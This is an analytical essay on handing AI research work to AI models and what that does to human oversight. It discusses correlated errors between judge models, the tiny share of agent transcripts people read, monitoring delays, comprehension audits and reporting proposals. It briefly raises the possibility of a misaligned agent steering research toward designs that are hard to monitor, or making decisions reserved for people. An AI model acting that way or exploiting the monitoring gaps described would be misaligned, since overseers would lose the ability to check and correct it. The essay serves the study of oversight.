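Companies increasingly have one model check another's work, and this is much less useful if both make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues examined how often they do in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured only the agreement beyond that. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65% of the questions. The measure of similarity is

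similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

Judge models gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. Judges are already known to prefer their own answers, and this preference seems to extend to answers from similar models. In another experiment, a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, and the stronger model improved more when the two had different strengths. Most worryingly, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

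Some of that last trend may come from faulty exam questions, because two good models will agree with each other against a wrong answer key. Multiple-choice exams are also a long way from reviewing research code. Even so, a moderate correlation would matter a good deal in practice. If two reviewers each miss a share *q* of serious bugs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

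When *q* is 30%, two independent reviewers together miss 9% of the bugs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 19.5%, and at 0.9 they miss about 28%, hardly better than one reviewer alone. Using models from different developers should help, but it will help less if capable models keep growing more alike, and distillation probably increases their similarity.

### How much people read

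A person is less likely than another model to share a model's blind spots, but people read very little of what agents do. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. After further automatic filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total, so people read at most about 0.0001% of them.

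The arithmetic is right, but the figure covers only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An engineer who directs an agent also reads some of its work, which the figure doesn't include.

Whether people read the right 50 transcripts matters more. If one in every thousand flagged transcripts showed a serious problem, reviewers who picked 50 at random each week would have about a 5% chance of seeing one that week. The automatic filters presumably do much better than chance, but Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

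Delay matters too, because an agent can keep working until someone stops it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. They also give the example of an incident with 5,000 flags, which would take about two years to clear at 50 a week. The example is somewhat unfair, since a company would surely assign more people to the review in an emergency, as they partly concede.

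Anthropic also treats it as good news that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues object that the rate of human intervention doesn't show whether people understand the code or only check that it seems to work. Staff may be intervening less because Claude's work is better or because they are paying less attention. The success rate can't fully settle which explanation is right, because a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

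Even people who read the evidence may adopt the model's conclusion, as the trial of secretly biased agents suggests. Agreement with the agents was 86%, but the agents' influence depends on how often people would have chosen the same option without them. Still, people who rely on an agent for both the facts and the recommendation have little basis for disagreeing with it.

### The case for automated oversight

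These criticisms hold automated oversight to a standard that human oversight never met. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 50 million transcripts a week would take more than 200,000 full-time readers. Companies never watched their human engineers that closely either. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is neither practical nor socially acceptable for people but is feasible for agents. Agents also leave logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, so an investigator can reconstruct a mistake in more detail than a human colleague could remember.

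The best evidence on this side is probably Anthropic's test in which its automatic code reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But Anthropic says its engineers had missed these bugs in their own code, so the test mostly had a model review code written by humans. A human and a model should share fewer blind spots than two humans or two models, so Claude may well find a smaller share of the bugs in code that Claude wrote. The test also leaves out the bugs that human reviewers caught and Claude would have missed, which would matter if the company dropped human review.

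Chan and colleagues offer a hopeful comparison with the history of programming. Programmers once wrote the processor's instructions almost one by one, in assembly language. Higher-level languages let them write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended, although they no longer read most of the instructions their computers ran. Reading research through a model may be no worse. The comparison is fair for routine code with good tests, but it works less well for safety research, because the compilers that translate programming languages follow fixed rules, rarely make mistakes, and don't translate some programs less accurately because of what the programs are for.

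The disagreement is partly about whether models become reliable faster than their output grows. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the share of AI-written work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it. This would help settle the question. If closely reviewed work had no fewer defects than the rest, human review would be adding little. If it had far fewer, the company would know roughly how many more defects to expect if it reduced review.

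### Ranking the stages

The table rates the stages from 0 to 2 on each of the four questions, where 2 is worst for oversight. People still choose the experiments and approve releases, so the ratings for those two stages assume that models have taken them over. All the ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Stage | Shapes the successor | Produces evidence | Errors stay hidden | Similar model checks | Total |
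|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Judging answers in training | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Choosing experiments (if handed over) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Red-teaming | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Writing research code and running experiments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Approval (if handed over) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Filtering | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
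| Design search | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Handing over evaluation affects human oversight most, because people use the results to decide whether to release a model, and little checks those results afterwards except experience with the model in use. The models that run and grade the tests are often related to the model they are testing. Evaluation also slightly influences what the next model is like, since developers tend to keep the version that scores best.

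A flaw in a judge model affects whatever the new model learns from its verdicts. The main chance to notice the flaw comes during evaluation, but a similar judge used there may share the flaw and miss it. Synthetic data can also pass on faults, but compilers and answer checks catch some of them without relying on another model's judgment.

If models chose which experiments to run, the worst mistakes would be hard to see, because people can't check the results of an experiment that was never run. Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could steer research towards designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources.

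For hidden errors, red-teaming gets a lower rating than evaluation because, once a model is released, the public tends to find the weaknesses that testers miss. A model that a company uses only internally gets no such scrutiny. Ordinary tests of research code catch crashes but not subtle mistakes in how a program calculates a result, and at Anthropic another Claude model reviews the changes.

Filtering and design search rank last, though they were among the first stages developers handed over. Researchers can check a filter by training small models on its output, and an ordinary program can detect a poor architecture by measuring its scores. Filtering is rated 1 for hidden errors because benchmarks may not reveal what is missing from the filtered data, such as the news articles that one classifier scored too low.

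Whether evaluation or judging ranks first depends on how much weight the question about shaping the successor deserves. If it counts *w* times as much as each of the other questions, evaluation scores 6 + *w* and judging scores 4 + 2*w*. They tie when *w* is 2, and judging ranks first when *w* is higher. People who consider the misalignment cycle the main danger therefore have more reason to worry about handing over judging than evaluation.

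The middle of the ranking is even less certain. Synthetic data gets a 2 for hidden errors on the assumption that the teacher and student share a base model. If they don't, a 1 is more reasonable, and its total falls to 4. Removing the question about similar checkers lowers research code to 3 and leaves judging, synthetic data, red-teaming and the choice of experiments tied at 4. But evaluation and judging score at least as high as filtering and design search on every question, so no choice of weights can put them below those two.

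Many people will think approval's score of 4 is too low. The four questions mostly concern how a handover affects people's information, but Chan and colleagues' definition of oversight also includes control. A company that handed over approval would directly give up control, however good its information was. This is a strong reason to keep approval with people, but it doesn't make their decisions well informed. If a committee relies on a faulty evaluation when it approves a release, it has no reason to use its authority to stop that release.

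The ranking of handovers by their effect on oversight differs from the order in which they happened. Developers handed over judging almost as early as filtering, though handing over judging affects oversight far more. The cost rule would predict this, because a company saves money on each verdict immediately but may not discover a loss of oversight for years.

### Auditing what people understand

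Bodkin and colleagues propose to test directly whether people still understand the work they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe, and questions the people who directed it. They have to answer without AI help, as in the oral defence of a thesis. The depth required varies:

- They need a thorough understanding of the design, the process, and how the implementation behaves.
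- They need a good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of the results.
- They don't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, beyond what the industry in general understands.

Someone in the group has to understand each important part, but no single person has to understand everything. If the group fails, it stops developing that work and holds back any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release and can have to roll back earlier releases.

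The audits cover only a sample, so they are better at finding a general decline than a rare lapse. If people failed to understand 20% of a company's projects, ten random audits would have an 89% chance of finding at least one such project, compared with 18% if the share were 2%.

Bodkin and colleagues found signs of a decline in human review in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects were producing more code, while human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments are a rough measure of review, since a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to add. Practices in open projects may also differ from those inside the leading companies.

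The proposal's main weakness is that a person can understand a wrong explanation. An engineer who prepares by studying an agent's summary might pass the audit and repeat the agent's mistakes, but the auditors also examine the work beforehand, so they might notice. Unlike most proposals to measure automation, this one specifies what happens when the result is bad. Bodkin and colleagues complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what values of their published measures they would slow down. They know of no existing system of checks on leading developers that makes this kind of understanding a condition of continuing.

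### Reporting automation and reserving decisions

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report automation levels for each type of task, using a common list, and to mark any line of research in which AI leads every task. This would make companies easier to compare, but the reports would be more useful for oversight if they gave separate levels for doing the work and checking it. A company whose models lead in filtering is in a very different position from one whose models also grade its safety tests with nobody checking the grades.

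The proposal also includes a list of decisions that each company commits to leave to people, such as those about large training runs, internal deployments, and shutting down agents or training runs. Companies would describe any case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. They would also report how much computing power agents may use for experiments of their own choosing, since an agent with a lot of computing power can set a research direction without anyone's formal approval.

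Reserving a decision for people means little if they approve whatever the agents recommend. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this by planting flawed proposals and counting how many of them people overrule. A similar test would plant flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. People may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results would probably make human review look better than it is. Apollo Research does this kind of testing for AI companies and might benefit from a rule requiring it. Even so, planted flaws would provide the evidence on human review that Anthropic and OpenAI currently lack.

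Chan and colleagues propose similar measures, including a survey of how people use AI in important decisions and a list of what agents may do without approval. They recommend reading such measures together. More use of AI in important decisions might be harmless by itself, but it would be a serious concern if defects in AI-written work were also rising. They suggest that companies report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. That might get more companies to take part, but totals would hide a single company that had gone much further than the rest.

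Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss much of this, because a model can help build its successor before the public sees it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) explains that it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts scientific research and work on a model before it reaches the market, and a company could argue that AI research falls under either exemption.

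The reports also need to be checked. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and to have them verify its safety practices and report incidents. METR's assessment is an early trial of such access. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers at least know where the public case is incomplete.

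According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety as part of the trial, but the check was dropped partway through. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Checking who really made a decision, or whether the people who approved it understood the evidence, will be considerably harder.
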